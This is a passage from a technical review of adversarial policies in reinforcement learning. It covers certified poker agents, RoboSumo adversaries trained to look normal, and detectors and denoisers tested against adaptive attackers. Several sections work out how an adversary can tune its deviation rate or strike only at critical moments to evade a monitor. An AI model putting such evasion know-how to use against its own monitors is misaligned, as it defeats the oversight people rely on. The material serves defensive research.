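Li and Huang tested the agent for 800 hands against each of 24 opponents. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the rest made small ones in many situations. By the end of the match, the agent was earning 0.209 chips per hand more than the value of the game, and its most exploitable strategy had a certificate of just under 0.15. Another agent, which used the same opponent model but played a full best response in half of its hands, earned about as much, 0.227 chips per hand, but had an exploitability of 2.04.

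They also tested three opponents that adapt. One played a best response to the agent's current strategy in every hand. Another set the teach-then-exploit trap by showing the agent a strong bad habit, then playing a best response once the agent began to exploit it.

| Opponent | Average loss per hand with the limit | Average loss per hand without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best response in every hand | About 0.014 | 1.79 |
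| Teach, then exploit | 0.009 | 1.25 |

The third opponent played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating, and the agent kept playing its own equilibrium strategy. Across three games and 36,000 hands, the agent never lost more in expectation than its certificate allowed, apart from small numerical errors.

An adversary trained to take as much as possible over a whole match might do better than these scripted opponents. The certificate would still apply, but it allows a loss of up to 0.15 chips per hand, or 120 chips in an 800-hand match. The gift rule gives a stronger guarantee because it never lets the agent's expected total fall below the value of the game. A designer could combine the two by setting the certificate's loss limit to the agent's running budget of gifts.

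### Two players and opposite interests

All of these guarantees depend on the game being two-player and zero-sum. Ganzfried uses the game of Chicken to show what goes wrong otherwise. Two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10.

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and averages −0.1. But a driver using this strategy against someone who never swerves averages −1.9. Always swerving is safer, since it never scores below −1, but it gives way to everyone. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, the equilibrium strategy is also the safest one, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them.

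Ganzfried proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes that its opponent is trying to hurt it with some probability and is otherwise acting in the opponent's own interest. In Chicken, the agent should play the equilibrium strategy if the probability of a hostile opponent is at most 10%, and always swerve if it is higher. This approach requires a good estimate of how often the agent will meet a hostile opponent, which a defender usually lacks.

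Extra players can work together or sacrifice themselves to hurt the agent. Two-player guarantees don't cover such players, including the neutral soldiers that attacked agents in StarCraft II. Even in a two-player zero-sum game, falling back on equilibrium play requires an equilibrium that someone can compute or approximate well, which rules out Go.

### Safe agents still have to detect weak opponents

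Where the conditions hold, the agent doesn't have to recognize an adversary, because it treats every opponent as a potential one from the first round. An opponent therefore gains nothing by evading detection, and has no delay before a switch to exploit and no weaker fallback to trigger on purpose. In a repeated game such as poker, each hand also starts afresh, so the agent never has to take over a position that another policy has ruined.

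An agent that plays the equilibrium strategy by default needs evidence to stop being cautious. It has to work out which opponents are weak, and in what way, before it can earn more than that strategy does. Its mistakes do less harm than an adversary detector's, because an agent that misses a weak opponent only gives up some profit, though that profit can be large. In the tournament McCracken and Bowling used, the player that chose its moves at random finished 20th out of 25.

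In Li and Huang's main test, an agent that knew each opponent's strategy could have earned 1.169 chips per hand. The certified agent earned 18% of that and made a clear profit against only 13 of the 24 opponents. It had particular trouble with the 12 opponents whose faults were small and widespread. In a separate series of longer matches, it began to exploit only one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

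An agent can also fail to exploit large mistakes if they are rare. In a bigger version of Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang tested the agent against three opponents that blundered in one uncommon situation. A best response would have earned at least 1.3 chips per hand against each of them. After 800 hands, the agent still hadn't seen that situation often enough to be sure of the mistake, and it had earned nothing beyond the value of the game.

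## Opponents trained to look normal in robot sumo

Equilibrium play protects a poker agent even from opponents it never detects. Nobody can compute an equilibrium for wrestling robots, so a defender in those games still has to rely on detection. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversaries in the earlier robot games only for winning, not for looking normal. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu and colleagues argue that such attacks are easy to spot even from a still picture. They trained adversaries that could stray only a limited distance from normal play and measured how well those adversaries still performed.

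### Mixing normal and adversarial play

At each step, the constrained opponent follows its normal policy $\hat\pi$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and an adversarial policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$. Its chance of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is therefore

$$\pi_\epsilon(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi(a \mid s) + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the opponent is normal, and at $\epsilon = 1$ it is an unconstrained adversary like those from 2019. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, if a normal opponent takes an action 10% of the time, this opponent can take it between 9% and 19% of the time. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the loss limit in poker.

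Liu and colleagues introduced the mixture partly to describe a hijacker who controls a machine only some of the time. An attacker with full control could adopt the same limit to look normal. In both cases, the attacker trains the adversarial policy with the mixing in place, so the policy learns to do as much damage as it can in the steps it controls.

The penalty that Caulfield Curley and colleagues proposed would train an adversary to fool one particular classifier. A limit on $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on any detector, so it may help the adversary evade many detectors, but it doesn't guarantee evading any particular one.

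### How far the game can drift

Liu and colleagues prove that an opponent close to normal at every step can change the states of the game only by a limited amount. Let $d(s)$ be the share of time the game spends in state $s$, with each step counting $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. If $\hat d$ describes games against the normal opponent and $d_\epsilon$ describes games against the mixture, then

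$$\sum_s \big|d_\epsilon(s) - \hat d(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Changing the opponent shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most $2\epsilon$ in total. A different state can change everything that follows, and the discounted weights of the future steps sum to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is the product of these two quantities, $2\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. It also applies to the victim's observations, as long as they depend only on the state.

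The sum on the left can never exceed 2, so the bound is useful only when the right side is less than 2. *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced the RoboSumo games, used a discount factor of 0.995. With that value, the right side is $398\,\epsilon$, so the bound stops being useful once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.005. The constrained adversaries in the experiments used $\epsilon$ values from 0.2 to 0.7.

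Long games weaken the guarantee because the adversarial policy is almost certain to act at some point. The chance that it hasn't acted after $t$ steps is $(1-\epsilon)^t$, which for $\epsilon = 0.02$ falls below one half after 35 steps and to about 1 in 24,000 after 500. The proof has to allow for one adversarial action changing the rest of the game. But a robot that makes one odd movement will often recover its normal motion, so the real drift may be much smaller.

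A companion result shows that if the victim's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total can change by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.995, this bound reaches the largest possible change when $\epsilon$ is only 0.0025. The theory therefore doesn't determine how much harm a disguised wrestler does.

### The RoboSumo experiments

In RoboSumo, two many-legged robots wrestle in a ring. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out or by making the opponent's body touch the ground. An episode lasts 500 steps in the original design. The robots are ants, bugs or spiders, and Liu and colleagues matched each type against its own kind. They trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, as Gleave and colleagues had.

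Against a victim with no defence, the attacker scored 0.59 at $\epsilon = 0.3$, 0.78 at $\epsilon = 0.7$ and 0.90 without a constraint, with a draw counted as half a win. Two evenly matched robots would each score 0.5, so the attacker gained 9, 28 and 40 points over an even match. It kept less than a quarter of the unconstrained gain at $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 70% at $\epsilon = 0.7$, so the harm in this game fell roughly in line with $\epsilon$. The study also retrained the victim, which lowered the attacker's scores further.

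These figures apparently come from the ants, the only robots the study describes retraining. A score of 0.90 requires at least 80% outright wins, whereas the 2019 adversaries never won more than 12% of the time against ants in a similar sumo game. The victims and the rules differed, but having four legs evidently doesn't make a robot safe from this kind of attack.

Liu and colleagues measured stealth by comparing the victim's observations in attacked games with those in normal games. Their main measure was the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest average squared distance the observations would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constrained adversaries caused smaller shifts than the unconstrained ones on this measure and on two other distance measures.

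Part of that difference may come from the results of the games. A victim that loses spends more time off balance or on the ground, so an adversary that wins less often will shift the observations less even if it wasn't trained to look normal. Liu and colleagues controlled for this by also comparing an adversary with $\epsilon = 0.2$ to an unconstrained one that won equally often. The constrained adversary still caused a much smaller shift.

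Disguise may still lower the win rate an attacker can reach. An unconstrained attacker can do anything a constrained one can, so its best policy must win at least as often. The researchers chose a pair with equal win rates, and the unconstrained adversary was probably not the strongest they could have trained. The comparison does show that some of the strangeness in earlier attacks was unnecessary. Training an adversary only to win doesn't discourage odd movements that have no effect on the result.

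Liu and colleagues also list the ten observations that varied most in normal games, under the constrained attack, and under the unconstrained attack. The constrained attack's list was closer to the normal one only among bugs, where it shared eight observations, against five for the unconstrained attack. Both attacks shared nine among ants and six among spiders. The lists don't show how far each observation moved, so they are weaker evidence than the distances.

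Liu and colleagues did not run a detector, and a small average shift can still be easy to detect if it comes from a few movements that no normal wrestler makes. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), which studies attacks on the observations of agents in a team, tests stealth more directly by running a detector of abnormal actions. It reports the detector's F1 score, which is high only if the detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct. A lower F1 score means a stealthier attack, though only against that detector.

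### How long an ideal detector would need

The step formula for the likelihood-ratio test gives an estimate of what a detector could have done. Suppose a normal opponent plays some action B 10% of the time, and the adversarial policy always wants to play B. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the mixture plays B in $0.9 \times 10\% + 10\% = 19\%$ of steps. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from normal play is

$$D = 0.19\,\ln\frac{0.19}{0.10} + 0.81\,\ln\frac{0.81}{0.90} \approx 0.037$$

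Divergence is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. With a false alarm probability of 1%, the detector needs $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats of evidence, which takes about 126 steps. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the mixture plays B in 11.8% of steps and the divergence drops to about 0.0017 nats per step, so detection takes about 2,700 steps, more than five times the length of an episode.

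The delay grows so quickly because small deviations produce disproportionately little evidence. When $\epsilon$ is small,

$$D \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\sum_a \frac{\big(\tilde\pi(a)-\hat\pi(a)\big)^2}{\hat\pi(a)}$$

which comes to $4.5\,\epsilon^2$ in the example. Halving $\epsilon$ halves the number of extra Bs but makes the detector wait about four times as long.

The formula divides by $\hat\pi(a)$, so the delay also depends on how rare the adversary's favourite action is in normal play. In the next table, $\epsilon$ stays at 0.02.

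| How often normal opponents play B | Approximate steps to alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 23,000 |
| 10% | 2,700 |
| 1% | 360 |
| Never | 50 |

In the last row, a single B reveals the adversary, and one appears after 50 steps on average. So a limit on $\epsilon$ doesn't by itself make an attack stealthy. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, make a similar point about attackers who tamper with a victim's own actions. Limiting the size of each change doesn't account for how the system reacts or which test the defender uses. Russo and Proutiere instead limit the average divergence per step, because it determines how long the best possible test takes to detect the attack.

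The example favours the detector by assuming that the steps are independent, that the probabilities are the same in every state, and that the detector knows both policies exactly, including $\epsilon$. Knowing $\epsilon$ matters a great deal because a test designed for $\epsilon = 0.1$ would hardly ever catch an adversary that used 0.02. That adversary's rate of 11.8% is closer to the normal 10% than to 19%, so the evidence would drift towards "normal". The defender could split the test's bets equally among five values of $\epsilon$, which lengthens each delay by at most about 35%.

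The detector in the example also sees every action, while a wrestler sees its opponent's position but not the opponent's joint forces. Liu and colleagues prove that, from any given state, a change in the opponent's policy can't change the probabilities of the next state by more than it changes the probabilities of the opponent's actions. The result holds for a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a detector that infers the actions from their effects will need at least as many steps as one that sees them directly. A detector that only checks whether the motion fits the simulator's physics will find nothing, because the same physics applies to an odd opponent.

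### Disguise limits the harm

A detector can be useful even if the adversary learns to evade it, because evasion forces the adversary to attack less. Suppose that each extra B does the same small amount of damage and that the fallback stops all further damage after an alarm. The table shows the number of extra Bs in a 500-step episode, using the average delay.

| $\epsilon$ | Approximate steps to alarm | Extra Bs without a detector | Extra Bs with a detector |
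| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 450 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 135 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 126 | 45 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 460 | 23 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 2,700 | 9 | 9 |

Without a detector, the adversary should always play B, which gives it 450 extra Bs. With a detector, its best choice is just below $\epsilon = 0.05$, where the alarm comes around the end of the episode and the adversary gets about 22 extra Bs. The detector therefore prevents 95% of the damage, although it often raises no alarm in time. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, it almost never raises one in time, but the adversary gets only nine extra Bs.

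By the same calculation, an ideal detector would need only 18 steps to detect an opponent trained to look normal at $\epsilon = 0.3$, where the attacker's score had already dropped to 0.59, if the robots' actions were as easy to tell apart as those in the example. Nobody has measured the divergence in RoboSumo, so the real delay could be shorter or longer. But an adversary might need an $\epsilon$ far below any that Liu and colleagues tested to hide from a good detector, and its score would then probably fall close to that of a normal opponent.

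If a defender can't make the victim robust, limiting the damage in this way may be the best option. Russo and Proutiere suggest that detection may be preferable when no robust policy exists.

The victim's own behaviour can also make hiding harder. *Identity Concealment Games* (2021) studies a hostile player who tries to pass for an ordinary one while its opponent tries to tell which it is facing. Exposure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When both sides play an equilibrium, the hostile player can't avoid a certain amount of exposure, but it can do better against an opponent that plays imperfectly. A victim trained only to win hasn't learned to expose adversaries, so it probably makes hiding easier than it needs to be.

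### Harm that needs little deviation

The trade-off between looking normal and harming the victim no longer holds if one rare action can defeat the victim. Suppose normal opponents take an action C once in 10,000 steps, and C makes the victim fall over immediately. A normal opponent plays C at least once in about 5% of 500-step games. An adversary that always tries to play C, with an $\epsilon$ of 0.005, does so at least once in about 92% of games.

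The first C multiplies the likelihood ratio by 51, but the alarm goes off only at a ratio of 100, so the victim usually falls without an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 40 might trigger the alarm at that moment, but too late to help. The adversary wins nearly every game while deviating from normal play by at most half a percentage point per step.

A chess program with one losing line has this kind of weakness, and a robot might have it too if a particular push at a particular moment defeats it. Liu and colleagues mention earlier attacks on victims' observations that strike only at critical moments. Their own mixture allows the same approach, because the adversarial policy can copy the normal one in most states and deviate only at those moments, keeping the average divergence well below what $\epsilon$ would allow. A defender therefore needs to know whether the victim loses through many small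 disturbances or a single one before relying on this trade-off.

Harmful play may not look strange. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, trained a blocker for You Shall Not Pass with an extra reward for exploring situations it had rarely visited. They did not instruct it to look normal, but it learned to intercept the runner in what they call a natural way, rather than collapsing on the ground like the 2019 adversary. The blocker's attack succeeded in 83.91% of games.

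A picture of an upright robot doesn't test a detector, and neither do the sumo images. The normal blocker wins only 47% of its games, so this adversary must be doing something different, and a statistical test might detect the difference. But the adversary may differ in how well it blocks, and then the detector would have the same trouble telling it from a strong newcomer. The fallback could also be a problem, because masking makes the runner worse against an ordinary blocker.

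### Evidence from many games

A defender that carries evidence over from game to game may detect an adversary that goes undetected in a single game. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the 2,700 steps needed amount to five and a half episodes, so the alarm should come in about the sixth. The adversary that relied on action C would usually trigger it by its second win. The fallback can then start from the first step of the next game, before the victim has lost its balance.

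To stay hidden for longer, the adversary has to deviate less in each game. The next table shows how the best $\epsilon$ in the original example changes with the length of the series.

| Games against the same opponent | Largest $\epsilon$ before the average delay fits in the series | Extra Bs per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.048 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.0046 | 2 |

The total number of extra Bs still grows, but only with the square root of the number of games. After 100 games it is about 205, compared with 45,000 for an adversary that always plays B and faces no detector.

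This works only if the defender knows that it is still facing the same opponent. In RoboSumo's multi-round matches, the same two robots meet in every round, so the defender can take this for granted. On a public server, an attacker could return under a new name, and the defender would have to start gathering evidence again.

A detector that uses longer records also needs a better model of normal play. Over 100 games, the adversary in the last row of the table plays B 10.4% of the time, and a detector sensitive enough to catch it would also flag any normal opponent with the same slight preference.

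## Detectors tested against attackers who know them

The estimates for robot sumo assume an adversary that adjusts its disguise to the detector, but Liu and colleagues never ran a detector against their wrestlers. The nearest experiments come from other settings, and several involve *observation attacks*, in which the attacker slightly alters the numbers or pixels the victim receives, rather than playing against it.

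### Repairing a falsified observation

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) protected simulated walking robots without retraining them. A detector checks each observation. If it raises an alarm, a second network, the *denoiser*, estimates the true observation, and the robot's usual policy acts on that estimate. This fallback lasts for only one time step unless the detector raises another alarm.

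Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. A variational one compresses the input into a probability distribution and draws a random sample from it before reconstructing. A recurrent one also remembers earlier observations. If $o_t$ is the observation, $z_t$ the compressed version and $h_t$ the memory, the detector trains on normal runs to maximize

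$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z_t \mid o_t, h_t)}\big[\log p(o_t \mid z_t, h_t)\big] - D\big(q(z_t \mid o_t, h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the compressed version close to a simple reference distribution. The detector learns to reconstruct only normal sequences, so it should reconstruct altered ones poorly. It raises an alarm when the reconstruction error in any single number exceeds a threshold.

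Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser by applying two kinds of attack to recorded observations and having the network recover the originals. This meant they didn't have to run a robot under attack, which could damage a real machine.

The tests covered five robots with two policies each. One policy, trained with TD3, always takes the same action in the same situation. The other, trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), acts partly at random. The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of policy and attack. For example, a trained attacker cut the TD3 humanoid's reward to 585, and the defence restored it to 5,130, close to the 5,438 that the defended robot earned without an attack. Some recoveries were much weaker. Under one attack, the PPO ant earned only 1,042 with the defence, compared with 5,538 without an attack.

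False alarms did little harm here. The least accurate detector flagged about 5% of normal observations, yet the defended robots kept 91% to 100% of their usual reward. A good denoiser returns a normal observation almost unchanged, whereas the runner in You Shall Not Pass does 31 points worse against a normal blocker with masking.

### When knowing the defence made the attack weaker

The attackers in those tests didn't know about the defence. Xiong and colleagues then adapted each attack to target the detector, the denoiser and the policy together. The "opposite" attack pushes the robot's action away from its usual choice. The "Q-function" attack pushes it towards actions with a low predicted value. The "enchanting" attack steers the robot through a planned series of bad actions, and the "optimal" attack trains an adversary by reinforcement learning.

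The table shows how adapting each attack changed the defended robot's reward. A negative number means that the attack became more harmful.

| Robot and policy | Opposite | Q-function | Optimal | Enchanting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, TD3 | +63% | +6% | +17% | +4% |
| Hopper, PPO | −16% | −18% | −12% | −11% |
| Walker, TD3 | +19% | +10% | 0% | +5% |
| Walker, PPO | +12% | −18% | −16% | +17% |
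| Half-cheetah, TD3 | −14% | +6% | +8% | +3% |
| Half-cheetah, PPO | −23% | +10% | +17% | +20% |
| Ant, TD3 | −28% | −17% | −14% | −18% |
| Ant, PPO | −24% | +40% | +11% | −22% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | +9% | +28% | −3% | −6% |
| Humanoid, PPO | +28% | +23% | +1% | +6% |

Adapting the attack made it more harmful in 16 cases and less harmful in 23. Xiong and colleagues explain that the attacker has to fool the policy and the detector at once, and that both autoencoders are partly random, which makes them harder to attack.

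This explains why a good attack is hard to find, but it doesn't show that none exists. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the plain attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as harmful as the plain one. Some of the adapted attacks apparently had no effect. The 63% increase left the hopper with a reward of about 3,620, slightly more than the 3,506 it earned with no attack. The TD3 walker earned about 4,770 under each of the four adapted attacks, compared with 4,712 with no attack.

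A fairer measure is each policy's reward under the most harmful of the eight attacks. By that measure, adapting the attacks lowered the worst known reward for four of the ten policies by 6% to 17%. For the other six, the most harmful attack was still one that had not been adapted.

Randomness may also offer less protection than these results suggest. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, note that other researchers have easily circumvented defences that only make an attacker's search harder. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can treat the detector's randomness as another uncertain part of its environment. Only the "optimal" attack used an adversary trained against the whole defended robot. In five of ten cases, that adversary did less harm than one trained without the defence, which suggests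 that its training went badly. The paper's main text and appendix also give conflicting accounts of how the adapted attacks target the detector.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the loss from an attack is at most a constant times the largest error the denoiser can make:

$$\max_{o}\big[V(o) - V(\text{den}(\hat o))\big] \;\le\; \beta\,\max_{o,\,\hat o}\,\big\|\text{den}(\hat o) - o\big\|$$

Here $V$ is the expected future reward, $o$ the true observation, $\hat o$ the altered one and $\text{den}(\hat o)$ the repaired one. The proof assumes that small changes in the observation cause only small changes in the policy's actions. Under the plain opposite attack, the denoiser's average error was between 0.022 and 0.057. But the bound depends on the largest error, which can't be determined from the average and which an adaptive attacker would look for.

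### Comparing real and predicted frames

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, had used a similar fallback for agents that play Atari video games. Their network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and the agent's own actions. The detector then compares what the policy would do on the real frame $x_t$ and on the predicted frame $\hat x_t$:

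$$D = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat x_t)\big|$$

Suppose an agent in Pong would move up with probability 0.8, down with probability 0.1 and stay still with probability 0.1 if it saw the predicted frame. On the real frame, the probabilities of moving up and down are swapped. $D$ is then 1.4 out of a possible 2. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead of the real one.

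This distance measures how much a strange observation changes the victim's behaviour, whereas a reconstruction error measures only how strange the observation looks. Because the distance ignores strange frames that don't affect the victim's choice, it could prevent some false alarms about harmless opponents.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on five games, with a million training frames for each. It compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images, and agents kept much of their score even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. In Pong, detection improved as the frame predictor became more accurate.

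None of these attackers knew about the defence. Lin and colleagues call adaptive attackers an open problem, but they expect the agent's memory to help, because an attacker can't change frames that the agent has already stored. They think an attacker would have to interfere over more steps to fool both the predictor and the policy, which would make the attack easier to notice. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, but it fits the sumo estimates, in which more frequent deviations led to faster detection.

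Other detectors have similar gaps. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes a detector that learns which of an agent's actions normally follow which and flags unusual sequences, but concedes that an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a detector for robot path planning whose detection rates stayed high as attack strength varied. Varying the strength of one attack doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker trained to evade it.

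### Training the detector as a player

Petrova and colleagues trained their detector against the best attack at every stage, rather than building it first and then looking for an attack. Their attacker steals data over a computer network and hides the traffic among a legitimate user's. The defender sees only the combined traffic.

If the attacker chooses action $f$, the detector $c$ catches it with probability $\rho_c(f)$, and otherwise the attacker earns $R(f)$. The defender chooses the detector first and assumes that the attacker will respond as well as possible:

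$$\min_c\,\max_f\,\big(1-\rho_c(f)\big)R(f), \qquad \text{with a false alarm rate of at most } \phi$$

In the simpler case where the defender can see the attacker's action, the solution is to inspect each action with probability

$$c(f) = \max\Big\{1 - \frac{V}{R(f)},\; 0\Big\}$$

so that no action earns the attacker more than $V$ on average. If $V$ is 10, the defender ignores actions worth 5, inspects actions worth 20 half the time and inspects actions worth 100 nine times in ten. A lower $V$ means more inspections and more false alarms, so the defender searches for the lowest $V$ that respects the cap.

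When the user's traffic hides the attacker's action, there is no such formula. Petrova and colleagues train a neural network in a loop:

1. They estimate the attacker's best response to the current detector by sampling many possible actions and improving each one.
2. They measure the detector's false alarm rate on normal traffic.
3. They adjust the network to catch the attacker's chosen action more often, with a penalty for exceeding the false alarm cap. The penalty grows while the rate is above the cap and shrinks while it is below.

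The loop produces many detectors, and some of them exceed the cap. The final defence picks one of two detectors at random for each decision. If one detector has a 7% false alarm rate and lets the attacker earn 50, and another has a 3% rate and lets the attacker earn 70, using each half the time gives a 5% false alarm rate and earnings of at most 60. The attacker may earn less than 60 because it doesn't know which detector it will face.

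Petrova and colleagues compared this defence with four standard anomaly detectors on 20,000 real network queries, with a false alarm limit of 5%. The last column follows from the other two.

| Detector | Attacker's average gain | Gain if undetected | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained in the game | 58.75 | 146.69 | 60% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 49% |
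| Isolation forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 54% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 43% |

The attacker could gain 46% more against the best standard detector than against the detector trained in the game; Petrova and colleagues round this figure to 50%. The isolation forest caught its attacker as often as the game-trained detector did, but its attacker could attempt a much larger theft, so detection rates alone would not show the difference.

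These numbers depend on finding the attacker's best response, which is fairly easy with only three traffic features. In 10,000 repeated searches, the estimate against the game-trained detector stayed between 58.37 and 58.75. Even with three features, the search took over 93% of the computing time in the tests on artificial data.

Finding a robot opponent's best response takes far longer. In a typical run, Petrova and colleagues' detector came close to its final performance after about 250 rounds of training. If each round needed a new adversary that took eight hours to train, as in the 2019 robot games, 250 rounds would take 83 days. A defender could shorten this by updating the previous adversary instead of training a new one. The payoff would also need to change, because a robot's attacker keeps whatever it gained before the alarm and may still beat the fallback policy.

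*Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (2024) proposes a similar contest in a simulated power grid, where the attacker learns to disrupt the grid's frequency while avoiding a classifier. Some defenders inspect the victim for hidden triggers before deploying it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that an adaptive attacker could get past such a detector, but its attack became over 19.6% less effective and took 14% to 59% longer to make the victim fail.

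### Compromised teammates

A compromised teammate resembles an adversarial opponent more closely, because it can do harm through its own actions. Kazari and colleagues built a teammate detector that scores how well an agent's actions fit a network's predictions, and tested it against a worst-case attack. They formulated the attack as a constrained reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent maximizes its reward while keeping another quantity within a limit.

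In simulations of several multi-agent tasks, Kazari and colleagues found that the detector caught state-of-the-art attacks and limited the impact of attacks it couldn't detect. This supports the idea from the sumo calculation that a detector can reduce the damage even when it never raises an alarm. However, harmful play should stand out more from a teammate, who normally helps the victim, than from an opponent, who is supposed to make the victim lose.

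The method originally predicted probabilities for a set of separate actions. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) extended it to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, by modelling normal behaviour as a Gaussian distribution.

Work from 2026 has produced more detectors but few clear tests against evasion. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tests a detector for compromised traffic signals on four scripted attacks, such as a signal that never changes phase. The detector is given the share of signals that are compromised and only has to rank them by suspicion. The paper leaves choosing an alarm threshold for later work, so its results don't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in practice.

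*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares each agent's activations with a running average from agents it classifies as normal. It updates that average gradually so that a compromised agent it has missed doesn't distort it too much. Attackers may also benefit from seeing activations. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) found that adversaries in simulated football that could see the victim's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million.

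Detection also has theoretical limits. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a hidden group of compromised agents that sees the team's planned actions and can replace its own. If the attacks are unrestricted, no algorithm can use public feedback alone to certify that the team is secure. The paper's learning method doesn't try to identify the compromised agents.

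*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attacker that aims to cause safety violations without being detected by a monitor that tracks the team's reward. This is possible when the reward doesn't capture all of the harm. In a zero-sum game the reward captures all of it, so an opponent can't hide its winnings from such a monitor or from the bandit that switches between a greedy and a conservative policy.

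### Opponents who act only through the game

Repairing an observation makes sense when someone has falsified it. But when an adversarial goalie lies on the ground, the kicker sees it correctly. A denoiser trained only on normal play might replace the goalie's pose with a more ordinary one, and the kicker would then respond to a pose the goalie isn't in.

That would be a more elaborate form of masking. A network that had learned how goalies move could keep their relative positions consistent, which might avoid the frozen relative positions that may have spoiled the kickers' shots in the replication. But the repaired image could still hide a real leg in a runner's path. No published experiment appears to have tried this form of masking.

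Comparing observed frames with predicted ones would have the same weakness as a behavioural test. A falsified frame can show something that didn't happen in the game, but an opponent's strange movement did happen, and a strong newcomer could also cause a mismatch.

Detection rates don't carry over directly either, because the two kinds of attacker face different limits. Xiong and colleagues let their attackers alter any part of the observation, including the robot's readings of its own joints, but only by a small amount. A goalie in Kick and Defend directly controls 24 of the 384 numbers the kicker observes, and it has to obey the simulator's physics. But it can move much further from normal play within those limits, which makes crude attacks easier to detect.

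Adaptive attacks are also harder to find when the attacker can act only through the game. An attacker who can alter the victim's observations and has access to its network can calculate how each small change will affect the next action, but an opponent in the game has to learn a sequence of movements whose effect may come much later. This slows the attacker down, but the attacker can still use ordinary reinforcement learning because the defended victim doesn't change.

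A defender could run this test on the robot games by building the detector and fallback into the victim and repeating the training that produced the original adversaries. Some training runs should start from the strongest existing adversary, and the defender should keep the best policy found at any stage. The adaptive attack would then do at least as well as the plain one, which was not true of most attacks on the denoising defence.
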